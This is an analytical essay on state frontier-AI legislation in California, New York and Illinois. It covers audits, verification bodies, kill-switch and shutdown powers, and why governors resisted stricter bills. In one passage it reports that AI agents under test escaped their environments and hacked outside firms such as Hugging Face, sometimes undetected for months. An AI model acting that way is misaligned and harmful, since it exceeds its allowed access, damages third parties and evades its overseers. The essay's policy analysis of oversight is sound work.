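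The audits begin in 2028. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) explains that large developers must follow their own safety frameworks and that a third party must report each year on whether they do. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that fails. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the test and acted on the result. The developer could probably pass the audit even if the test was too easy, because the law lets developers choose their own tests.

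Even so, SB 315 offers the best evidence of how a governor reacts to an audit rule on its own. Legislators in California and New York removed the audit requirements from SB 53 and RAISE before the final votes, so Newsom and Hochul never had to decide on them. Newsom did receive an audit requirement in SB 1047, but that bill also included a release ban and a shutdown duty. Since Pritzker signed SB 315, the other two legislatures may have given up their audits too early. His signature doesn't prove that they did, because Illinois acted after two other states had already set the basic rules.

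The industry seems to have given Pritzker little reason to hesitate, since its lobbyists had wanted Illinois to help create a common national standard. A company can want common rules without wanting audits, but developers may have accepted the audits in order to keep everything else the same.

Pritzker presented the law as a substitute for federal action. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quoted him as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but that many of them were "captive to special interests". He was still promoting the law in September, when he mocked President Trump's view that the only AI guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

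Pritzker went as far as his legislature by signing SB 315, but the bill was limited. It contains no restraint provision, so his signature doesn't show whether he would have accepted a ban on releasing dangerous models.

### California's voluntary verifiers

Illinois requires large developers to have an audit, but the two laws on outside checks that Newsom signed in September 2026 focus on who is fit to carry them out. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for the state to certify "independent verification organisations", which assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

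SB 813 doesn't require developers to use the new organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". After the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and will convene working groups on safety standards.

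A voluntary scheme can still change what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will commit to outside monitoring, according to *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost. State standards would make it harder for them to choose a friendly or unqualified monitor and call the result independent. But a developer with something to hide has the least reason to volunteer.

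Signing these laws did not put Newsom at odds with the leading labs. Curi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills, and that OpenAI changed its position in the same week that Newsom signed them. The Legislature had already passed the bills by then, so legislators voted for outside verification before OpenAI supported it.

### What the September order asked for

On 18 September, about a week after signing the two laws, Newsom told state agencies to study whether California should make outside checks compulsory. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider at least four:

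- Large frontier developers would have verification organisations working inside their labs, where they would carry out periodic audits and evaluations.
- These organisations would also verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to produce.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and a verification organisation would keep checking that it worked.
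- Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The proposals for audits and a kill switch closely resemble the yearly audit and shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order's proposals are stricter in some ways. An SB 1047 auditor would have checked whether the developer was meeting its duties, whereas the new verifiers would also evaluate the models from inside the company. The order recounts Newsom's record on AI, including the expert group he convened in 2024 and his signing of SB 53, but doesn't mention the veto.

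None of this placed a new duty on developers. An executive order directs the governor's own agencies, and this one asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order did speed up work on the verifier laws, giving the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish application rules for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 for related work on auditors. California could hardly enforce compulsory verification before mid-2027, because it will not have certified anyone to do it.

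### What the November report proposed

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went beyond the questions in the order. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set minimum safety standards for all AI companies instead of letting them set their own. Developers would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy a model.

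| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | California law in December 2026 | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes its own protocol and must take reasonable care | Developer writes its own framework | State sets a minimum |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of compliance | Voluntary | Compulsory testing and verification at every stage |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No rule | Developer needs a verified shutdown protocol; state can order an emergency shutdown |
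| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent threats | 48 hours for most; 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks |
| AI that builds AI | No cap | No cap | State could impose a cap later |

#### The power to order a shutdown

The state's power to order a shutdown is a stronger restraint provision than anything in SB 1047. Under that bill, the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction if a developer refused to shut down a model. Under the new proposal, state officials could order an immediate shutdown of systems they considered dangerous, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported. This would be faster than going to court, but it would give officials wide discretion over a product that many people and businesses may depend on.

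The phrase "kill switch" makes the mechanism sound simpler than it is. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) notes that the report describes several layers of intervention instead of a single on-off switch. It also quotes lawyer Parag Amin, who compared a kill switch to the fire extinguishers businesses must keep. The comparison fits the duty to build a shutdown mechanism but not the power to order a shutdown, because a business decides for itself when to use its extinguisher.

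#### The power to cap AI research by AI

The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of the three states' legislatures has voted on anything similar. This proposal bears more directly on the pace of AI development than any of the others. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote that he had not expected to find such a measure on page six.

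But the state would hold the power in reserve until automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. The report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the website of a campaign for quick legislation, quotes and objects to this sentence. The campaign wants a cap now because it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear.

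The campaign has a point, since a standby power is useful only if the state notices the danger in time. Much of the evidence would be in the companies' records of how much research their AI systems were doing and how well. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, agreed with the report that verification organisations should make this kind of monitoring their first priority. California has not certified any of these organisations yet, so for at least several months the state would have to rely mainly on what developers told it.

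But a cap that took effect now would need a definition that nobody has settled. Developers could evade a rule against research "without human input" by having a few employees approve the AI's work. A rule against all research by AI would cover ordinary tools that help engineers write and test code. The report's approach leaves time to find a workable definition between these two, though it may come too late.

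#### What the report left to legislators

The report does not settle who should choose and pay the verifiers, one of several design questions that Bullock noted were left to the Legislature. A verifier that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to overlook problems, whereas one that the state assigns has less to lose by reporting them.

AVERI also welcomed a change to the definition of a large developer. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would fall under the main duties even if they had little revenue. Such start-ups can currently avoid most of SB 53's duties.

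The governor's office collected both comments on a page of praise for the report, so they do not show how widely people support it. Even on that page, Andrew Freedman, another advocate of independent verification, expected disagreements over logistics, timing, costs and how to divide power between the states and the federal government.

The main recommendations do not include a release ban like the one in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The state could perhaps write minimum standards with the same effect. Until someone drafts them, it is hard to say whether the proposal as a whole is stricter than SB 1047. The proposal gives the state more power in an emergency and over AI research, but it is less definite about what a developer may release.

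### From a proposal to a law

A governor who is more cautious than the legislature can veto a bill, but one who wants to go further has to propose something and persuade legislators to pass it. For the cap on AI research to become law, a legislator would have to introduce a bill, both chambers would have to pass it, and a governor would have to sign it. Even then, no developer would have to slow down until officials concluded that the risk of catastrophe was serious enough to use the power the law gave them.

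Newsom has very little time for these steps because his term ends in early January 2027. He first raised the idea of a special session in an interview with Politico on 17 September. In a special session, legislators meet outside their normal calendar to deal with a particular subject, and the resulting laws could take effect sooner than ordinary ones. On 23 November he told the Sacramento Press Club, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner." Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported three days later that legislative leaders had made no public commitment.

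Newsom could call the session without the leaders' agreement, but he could not make them pass anything. He told the press club he wanted to do something that "actually would produce a result". A session that ended without a law would embarrass him and might make the proposals look less popular than they are.

By 1 December Newsom had turned to a smaller step. At a Politico event in San Francisco, he said he would issue an executive order the following week "amplifying" newly drafted legislation, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), another CalMatters story. Agencies would start administrative work on laws he believes could pass in the next few months. This might save some time if the bills pass, but much of the preparation will be wasted if they fail or change a great deal.

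Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report, but did not name them. The story points to McNerney, who has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and to Senator Josh Becker, who has proposed a bill on "pacing" AI development. Newsom has gone further than anything the Legislature has passed, but at least one legislator, Becker, had announced a bill to slow AI development in October, before the report came out.

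#### Are legislators now the cautious side?

The leaders' silence is weak evidence of opposition, although it looks like a reversal of 2024, with a governor asking for strict rules and a legislature holding back. A new Legislature takes office on 7 December, and its leaders may prefer to wait a few weeks and work with the governor who will have to carry out the laws. They can support every recommendation in the report and still see no need for a special session.

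Newsom may also have an incentive like the one that the brake hypothesis attributes to legislators, who can get credit for boldness without living with the consequences by voting for a strict bill that they expect the governor to stop. He can do the same by proposing strict powers that he expects won't reach his desk before he leaves. But a governor who only wanted credit could have just issued a press release. Newsom also plans to have agencies prepare for the laws, which would be at least some effort towards passing on a workable plan. When a reporter asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he answered that he was doing his job and that there was "no time to waste".

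Governor-elect Xavier Becerra is now more likely than Newsom to call any special session. Becerra described the November report as "a starting point that I will build on", and said he intended to move quickly with the Legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". His list covers most of the report's main recommendations, but it does not mention a cap on AI research by AI, the measure that would most directly slow development. He did not reject the cap, and said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to".

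### Why did Newsom change course?

The simplest explanation is the AI incidents of 2026. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newsweek reports that OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in August and wrote that highly capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Anthropic's agents also left their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The press release for the November report describes dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In the same week, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public.

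In 2024, Newsom argued that regulation needed a basis in evidence. He could then describe a loss of control over AI as hypothetical, but not after these events, in which agents hacked real companies, in some cases undetected for months. His proposals also fit the incidents closely. SB 53's narrow reporting rules might not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, and in his September order he asked how to change that.

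The incidents explain the order's timing less well. OpenAI had described the Hugging Face breach in August, but Newsom did not issue his order until mid-September. In between, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and outside monitoring, and several other industry leaders backed his call for a slowdown. An Anthropic researcher also resigned, warning that AI could "kill all humans". Newsom's order mentions company leaders who wanted to pace development and invited stricter regulation.

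The labs' change of position removed one of the main obstacles of 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Curi notes that developers were already working towards kill switches when Newsom asked for them, and a governor can much more easily demand something that companies say they are building anyway. Newsom's record also fits this explanation. He vetoed the frontier bill that the large labs fought hardest, and signed one they could tolerate and two that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. But it is less clear that developers would welcome a state power to shut down their models or cap their research, so a wish to stay close to the labs can't easily account for everything in the November report.

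Presidential ambition probably also played a part. Newsom is a likely candidate for 2028, and other possible Democratic candidates spoke about AI in the same week in September. Former Vice President Kamala Harris called for slower development of advanced AI, and Pritzker promoted the Illinois law. Newsom's administration released the November report in Washington, and in his statements about it he attacked Trump for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Both suggest that he had voters outside California in mind.

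But people already saw Newsom as a future presidential candidate when he vetoed SB 1047, so ambition alone doesn't explain why he changed his mind. The public mood had changed more than his ambitions. Probably few voters thought much about SB 1047 in 2024, but after the hacking incidents, a national candidate could gain from raising AI safety or lose from ignoring it.

Newsom's change of course seems to have been mainly about the danger of losing control of powerful models, and he did not come to support AI regulation in general. On 30 September, twelve days after his order, he signed limits on the use of AI in patient care and in firing workers, but gave unions only part of what they wanted, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026). Unions are important in Democratic primaries, so a governor guided only by ambition might have given them more.

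The incidents were probably the most important cause, partly because they strengthened the others. They alarmed the public, which gave candidates a reason to talk about AI safety, and they made it harder for developers to argue that they needed no outside checks. It is unclear how far Newsom's own views on regulating the labs have changed, because he has not had to decide since 2024 on a strict bill that the labs opposed. Newsom's term is about to end, so Becerra is more likely to face that decision.

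## Why might a governor be more cautious than the legislature?

In 2024 and 2025, Newsom and Hochul each wanted a weaker AI law than legislators of their own party had passed. Such conflicts are common. MultiState found that in the 2025–2026 sessions, governors vetoed more bills in states where one party controlled the whole government than in states where the parties shared power. California had one of the two highest veto rates in the country.

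Bargaining theory helps explain why the governors got their way. Kousser and Phillips, in *The Power of American Governors* (2012), tracked 1,088 proposals that governors made in their annual addresses. Legislatures passed 41% of them and a compromise version of another 18%. Governors did better on budgets, which both sides need, than on policy bills, because legislators who are content with existing law can ignore a governor's proposal. With the frontier AI bills, it was legislators who wanted a new law, while Newsom and Hochul could accept not having one. That gave the governors more bargaining power, but it doesn't explain why they wanted milder laws.

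### One person's signature

A legislator casts one vote among dozens and can blame the other chamber, the amendments or the governor if a law turns out badly. The governor acts last and alone, and Kousser and Phillips note that the public holds governors accountable for most failures, even though governors can't write laws. If a large AI company had left California because of SB 1047, far more voters would have known that the governor had signed the bill than how their Assembly member had voted.

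A governor could also be blamed for a disaster that followed a veto, but in 2024 the possible harm from signing was easier to picture. A company that moved its staff to Texas would name the law as the reason, whereas nobody would notice a catastrophe that the law had prevented. The hacking incidents of 2026 made voters more likely to blame a governor for doing too little, which fits Newsom's change of course.

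Pritzker had the same responsibility as the other two governors and still signed a law with audits. He took less risk because two large states already had similar rules. But SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the country when Newsom signed it.

### The state budget

California depends heavily on its income tax. The tax brought in an estimated $152.4 billion in 2025–26, compared with $45.3 billion from the corporation tax, according to *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature on the budget.

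Much of this money depends on technology share prices. Large technology companies pay their employees partly in shares, and the state taxes those shares at their price on the day the employee receives them. An engineer who receives 1,000 shares has $100,000 of taxable income if the price that day is $100, and $200,000 if it is $200. In December 2025, the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that stock pay at California technology companies supplied about 10% of the income tax withheld from pay, or roughly $10 billion a year.

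Investors also pay income tax when they sell shares at a profit. The California Department of Finance raised its income tax forecast by $36.7 billion in the governor's 2026–27 budget, including $21.2 billion from higher capital gains and $13.3 billion from withholding. Yu (2026) reported in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that Newsom's last budget relied largely on revenue from the AI boom to delay major cuts to healthcare. In *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates*, Sisney quoted a budget passage in which the administration also saw a possible windfall from share offerings by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI.

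A governor in this position has good reason to avoid anything that might lower share prices or drive engineers away. This was already true in 2024, when stock pay had produced most of the recent growth in tax withholding and the state was closing a $56 billion budget gap. Legislators depend on the same revenue, but the governor has to propose a balanced budget.

However, the state's dependence on AI grew after 2024, while Newsom became more willing to regulate. He released his proposal for emergency shutdown powers on 18 November 2026. The same day, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, warned that the stock market looked like a speculative bubble and that a crash could bring deficits of more than $30 billion a year. Newsom may have found the proposal easier to make because he won't have to write the next budget. But Governor-elect Becerra will have to write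 it, and he supports most of the same proposals.

The budget also explains less about New York, where Hochul insisted on a much weaker bill even though she had a smaller AI industry to protect. *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, cites figures from Carta, a platform that startups use to manage their shares. In the year to mid-2025, the Bay Area attracted 51% of the funding for US AI startups on the platform, and New York State attracted 11%.

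### Lobbying one person instead of many

Opponents of a popular bill can often stop it more easily at the governor's desk than on the floor. They would have had to take away eight of SB 1047's 48 votes to defeat it in California's Assembly, and 44 of RAISE's 119 to defeat it in New York's. In each case, persuading one governor could achieve the same result. A committee chair who can hold or amend a bill offers opponents a similar shortcut, though.

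*Institutional Characteristics and State Policy Priorities*, an analysis of state data from 1982 to 2011, found that interest groups generally influenced a state's priorities more than the organisation of its legislature and governorship did, while public opinion usually influenced them less. This makes it plausible that industry pressure mattered, but gives no reason to think it worked better on governors than on legislators.

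AI companies and investors have spent far more on politics since the SB 1047 fight. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

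AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

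Leading the Future and Public First spent more on Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, than on any other candidate. When he ran for Congress in 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

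This money is poor evidence for why governors were more cautious than legislators. It went mainly to federal races, and the attack on Bores should have frightened legislators at least as much as governors. The timing doesn't fit well either:

- **SB 1047:** Newsom vetoed the bill eleven months before Leading the Future existed.
- **SB 53:** Newsom signed the bill even though technology companies had put millions into super PACs, as Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported.
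- **RAISE:** Leading the Future was active during Hochul's negotiations, so it may have influenced her, but there is no direct evidence that it did.
- **SB 315:** Pritzker signed the bill less than two weeks after the primary that Bores lost.

Ordinary lobbying explains governors' caution better than election spending does. Lobbying was heavy before both the 2024 veto and the New York rewrite, while by October 2026 even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

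### National ambition

A governor who hopes to become president needs donors and voters from outside the state. The hope is realistic, since Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush were all governors first. Presidential ambition probably made Newsom more cautious about SB 1047 in 2024, because technology investors could help pay for a national campaign and few voters were likely to choose a president based on the bill.

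By 2026, however, candidates for president had reason to look tough on AI companies. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. That November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. People can oppose a nearby data centre without having a view on frontier models, but Curi reports that politicians in both parties were using the anger over data centres against their opponents.

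Ambition therefore seems to make governors more responsive to national opinion and donors, which can make them either more cautious or bolder. This explanation also fits Hochul less well, because she was seeking re-election in New York when she negotiated over RAISE and needed the same voters who had elected the bill's supporters.

### The agencies that have to run the law

Legislators can pass a law and move on, but the governor's agencies have to hire staff, write rules and answer for mistakes. These agencies also have much of the expertise. Boushey and McGrath (2016) studied state regulations from 1990 to 2010 and found that as legislators lost policy expertise, they relied more on professional agencies to define problems and develop solutions. *Gubernatorial Administration* (Seifter, 2015) describes governors as the drivers of state government, partly because they control these agencies.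 A governor's staff may therefore notice practical problems that legislators miss, such as whether the state can hire engineers who understand frontier models.

Newsom's stated reasons for his vetoes suggest that cost and administration matter in many ordinary cases. Of the 183 bills he vetoed after the 2024 session, he cited the budget for about 40% and bad policy for about 40%, sometimes citing both (CalMatters, 2024). The same analysis listed SB 1047 among the bills whose goals he wanted to pursue another way. In his 2025 veto messages, he used the word "duplicative" 16 times, according to CalMatters. Chris Micheli, a veteran lobbyist, estimated that political considerations decide only a small number of bills, but SB 1047 was controversial enough to be one of them.

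The explanation fits so far. SB 1047 would have given state agencies a lot of work, including writing auditing rules and updating the computing threshold every year. Illinois's audits require less of the state because outside auditors do the checking.

Concern about agency workload does not easily explain Hochul's choices in New York. She could have kept RAISE's deployment ban without giving her own agencies much work, because the attorney general would have enforced it. Instead she removed the ban and accepted a new office that gave her administration more work. She seems to have cared more about who controlled the law and how much it required of companies than about limiting her staff's workload.

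### Pressure from Washington

Governors deal with the federal government over money and emergencies, so they have more to lose than individual legislators if a president retaliates. They may also hesitate to use up political goodwill on a law that Congress could soon override. President Trump increased both risks in December 2025 with an executive order on state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. The order could not repeal a state law by itself.

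Federal policy affected Newsom's vetoes in 2025. He cited the federal government's "hostile economic policies" in 28 of them, usually as a reason not to spend money. But in the same season he signed SB 53, which cost the state little.

The December order seems to have made Newsom more defiant. For a Democrat with national ambitions, a fight with Trump over AI was an opportunity as well as a risk. Newsom said that Trump and his adviser David Sacks were "running a con", and his office listed California's rules on frontier models among the protections at risk. In the same statement, it boasted that California was home to 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies.

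Hochul signed RAISE about a week after Trump's order, so the order did not deter her from enacting a law. It may have made California's text more attractive, because matching state laws weaken the complaint that companies face a patchwork of rules. However, she had reportedly asked for California's text at the start of the talks, probably before the order was signed.

Illinois provides the clearest evidence against fear of preemption as an explanation. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the US House released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A governor who feared preemption would have waited to see what Congress did, but Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before Trump returned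 to office.

### A sincere disagreement

Newsom and Hochul may simply have thought that the strict bills were bad policy. Governors could disagree with legislators about this because they represent a wider constituency. *Institutional Characteristics and State Policy Priorities* found that legislators press for benefits to particular groups, while governors favour goods that everyone shares. But a strong economy and protection from catastrophe are both shared goods, so this finding doesn't predict which a governor would put first.

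One test of a governor's sincerity is whether they apply the same principles elsewhere. Newsom's record is mixed. He signed SB 53 even though it had two of the faults he had found in SB 1047. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, also argues that an order he issued in 2026 creates the kind of blunt rule he had rejected in 2024. The order told agencies to develop certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Companies would have to explain their policies on matters such as "harmful bias", which the order doesn't define, and the requirement would be the same whether their product summarises meetings or predicts crime.

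The comparison between state purchasing rules and SB 1047 is only partly fair. A state can set terms for what it buys, and a company that dislikes them can sell to someone else. SB 1047 would have applied to developers whether or not they wanted state contracts.

Newsom may also have sincerely believed that heavy rules would do a young industry more harm than good, a simpler concern than the arguments in his veto message. This fits his speeches in 2024 and his support for a milder bill in 2025. It also fits his shift in 2026, because the hacking incidents had given him the evidence he wanted, although the labs' change of position may also have mattered.

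### What differed between the four decisions

| | SB 1047: vetoed, 2024 | SB 53: signed, 2025 | RAISE: rewritten, 2025 | SB 315: signed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's final responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governor's ambition | Presidency | Presidency | Re-election | Presidency |
| State's AI industry | Very large | Very large | Much smaller | Small |
| Industry's position | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed | Anthropic in favour; trade groups opposed | Technology lobbyists opposed | Lobbyists wanted a common standard |
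| Federal pressure on state AI laws | Low | Growing | Executive order a week earlier | Order in force; House draft bill |
| Restraint provision in the passed bill | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Responsibility and ambition were present each time, so neither alone can explain the different outcomes. The size of the local industry doesn't explain them either, because Newsom made opposite decisions a year apart in the same state. Federal pressure was lowest at the time of the only veto.

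The outcomes match the bills' contents most closely. Both bills with a restraint provision were vetoed or rewritten, while both bills without one became law as passed. Industry opposition follows nearly the same pattern, as expected, since companies have the most reason to fight a bill that could stop them from releasing a product. Four decisions are too few to separate the two causes completely.

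SB 53 gives some reason to think that the bills' contents mattered in their own right. Newsom signed it despite resistance from OpenAI, Meta and several trade groups, so industry opposition wasn't enough to stop a mild bill. A governor's decision on a strict bill that the large developers had accepted would be more informative, but none of the three governors has yet received such a bill.

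## Do legislators vote for strict bills because they expect the governor to hold them back?

Some legislators may vote for strict bills because they expect the governor to weaken or veto them, but there is little sign that such votes account for the wide margins. Of the 35 California Assembly members who voted for SB 1047 and were still in office a year later, 32 also voted for SB 53, which Newsom was much more likely to sign. Fourteen Democrats who seem to have been present did not vote for SB 1047, even though the chance of a veto made a yes vote safer. Reliance on the governor is a more plausible explanation for the vote on New York's RAISE Act, because legislators there know that governors often rewrite bills, but inattention explains that vote at least as well.

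### A simple model

The brake hypothesis is that some legislators who voted yes would have voted no, or not voted, if they had expected the bill to become law as written. It does not cover members who expected a veto but would have voted yes anyway.

Suppose a member gains a benefit *b* from being seen to support a bill and suffers a cost *c* if the bill becomes law, which happens with probability *p*. The member votes yes if:

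*b* − *p* × *c* > 0

A member with *b* = 2 and *c* = 5 votes yes if the chance of the bill becoming law is 0.3, because the expected loss is 1.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.5. If the chance is 0.9, the expected loss rises to 4.5, which leaves a net loss of 2.5, so the member votes no. The member's vote changes at *p* = 0.4, the ratio of *b* to *c*.

One vote rarely decides whether a bill passes, so if a strict law drives employers out of a legislator's district, the district suffers however the legislator voted. The main risk of voting yes must therefore be blame for the law.

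The governor's likely decision matters only to members who would gain something from voting yes (*b* is positive) but would lose more if the bill became law (*b* is smaller than *c*). Members who think the law would do good have no such loss to weigh, and those who gain more from the vote than they could lose from the law will vote yes even if the governor is certain to sign. An expected veto doesn't make a yes vote attractive to members who would lose support by casting it. The hypothesis could therefore be true of only a handful of the members in a majority.

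### Where the idea comes from

David Mayhew argued in *Congress* (1974) that members of Congress seek re-election partly by taking positions that voters like. Members gain from this even if nothing happens as a result, because voters reward the position and not the outcome. This gain is the benefit *b* in the model.

In *The Politics of Blame* (2001), Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty explained why a legislature might pass a bill it expects the president to veto. The veto can make the president look extreme to voters, and they found that presidents' approval ratings tended to fall after vetoes. This motive makes most sense when the president's opponents control Congress. It doesn't fit the AI bills well, because Democratic legislators had little to gain from making Newsom or Hochul, fellow Democrats, look extreme.

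Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) offers another explanation for vetoed bills. Legislators often don't know exactly what a president will accept, so they may pass a strong bill, lose it to a veto and then pass a weaker one. SB 1047 and SB 53 followed much the same path. Legislators who bargain this way want as much of the strict bill as they can get, while those described by the brake hypothesis don't want it to become law. Both would vote the same way, so only their actions before and after the vote could distinguish them.

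### The Senate's two votes on repealing Obamacare

The clearest known case of an expected veto affecting legislators' votes comes from the US Senate. In December 2015, senators voted 52–47 to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law known as Obamacare. President Obama was certain to veto the bill, and did so the next month. In July 2017, when President Trump was eager to sign a repeal, the Senate rejected a very similar text 45–55.

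Of the 52 senators who had voted for repeal in 2015, 48 were still in office for the second vote. Six of them, or one in eight, switched to no once repeal could really happen: Lamar Alexander, Shelley Moore Capito, Dean Heller, John McCain, Lisa Murkowski and Rob Portman. A seventh Republican, Susan Collins, voted no both times. The votes of the six who switched would have been enough to pass repeal.

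Other things changed between the two votes besides the switch from a certain veto to a certain signature. By 2017 the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the bill would leave 32 million more people uninsured within a decade, and some senators wanted a replacement ready before they repealed anything. But the comparison could also understate the effect of the expected veto. Enough Republicans had announced their opposition beforehand that the second vote looked sure to fail, so some of the 42 who voted yes again may have been taking a position with no risk of the bill becoming law. Even so, most of the 2015 supporters presumably wanted it to become law.

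### How safe was a yes vote in California?

In the model, a vote for a strict bill is safe only if the member is fairly confident that the governor will stop it. Assembly members could not be confident of this in August 2024. On the day SB 1047 cleared the Legislature, CalMatters reported that it was unclear whether Newsom would veto it. One of the bill's sponsors was already looking forward to his signature, which it said would be "a historic moment for responsible tech" (Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024)).

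If the member in the example had thought a veto and a signature equally likely, they would have voted no, because the expected loss of 2.5 is more than the benefit of 2. A yes vote would have made sense only to members who were more confident of a veto or had less to lose from the law. By contrast, the senators who voted to repeal Obamacare in 2015 knew that the president would veto the bill.

If legislators vote for strict bills because they expect the governor to hold them back, support should have grown as a veto looked more likely over the summer. In the Senate it fell slightly, from 32 ayes in May to 30 in August. The bill had also become milder, because the Assembly's amendments "drastically" narrowed its requirements, according to an official Senate analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

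The individual votes listed in the analysis show little movement between May and August. Of the 32 senators who voted yes in May, 29 voted yes again in August. Josh Becker, a Democrat, and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, a Republican, switched to no. Dave Min, a Democrat who was running for Congress, did not vote in August. Ben Allen, a Democrat with no recorded vote in May, voted yes in August. The noes rose from one to nine, mostly because six senators who had not voted in May voted no in August. Five of them were Republicans, and the sixth, Marie Alvarado-Gil, had just left the Democratic Party to become one.

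The August vote therefore followed party lines except for Becker, the only Democrat to vote no, and Scott Wilk, the only Republican to vote yes. Becker, who represents part of Silicon Valley, did roughly the opposite of what the brake hypothesis predicts. He voted against a strict bill when the governor might well have vetoed it. In October 2026, when the governor was asking for stronger rules, Becker announced his own bill to slow AI development.

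### The Democrats who did not vote for SB 1047

The Assembly's roll call is more evidence against the hypothesis. Seven Democrats voted no, though members of their party almost never do: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Three of them, Low, McCarty and Rivas, were running for other offices that November, so they had more reason than most to care how the vote looked.

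Another nine Democrats did not vote. Seven of them were probably present, because the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists them as voting on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047. Those seven could also have added votes for the bill later the same day, but did not. The other two, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, voted on neither of the adjacent bills and may have been absent.

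Together with the seven who voted no, this makes fourteen Democrats, more than a fifth of the party's members in the chamber, who apparently chose not to vote for the bill. If the prospect of a veto meant that a yes vote carried little political risk, they still declined to cast one. Some may have thought Newsom would sign the bill, but others probably saw no benefit in voting for it, given how many companies and senior Democrats opposed it.

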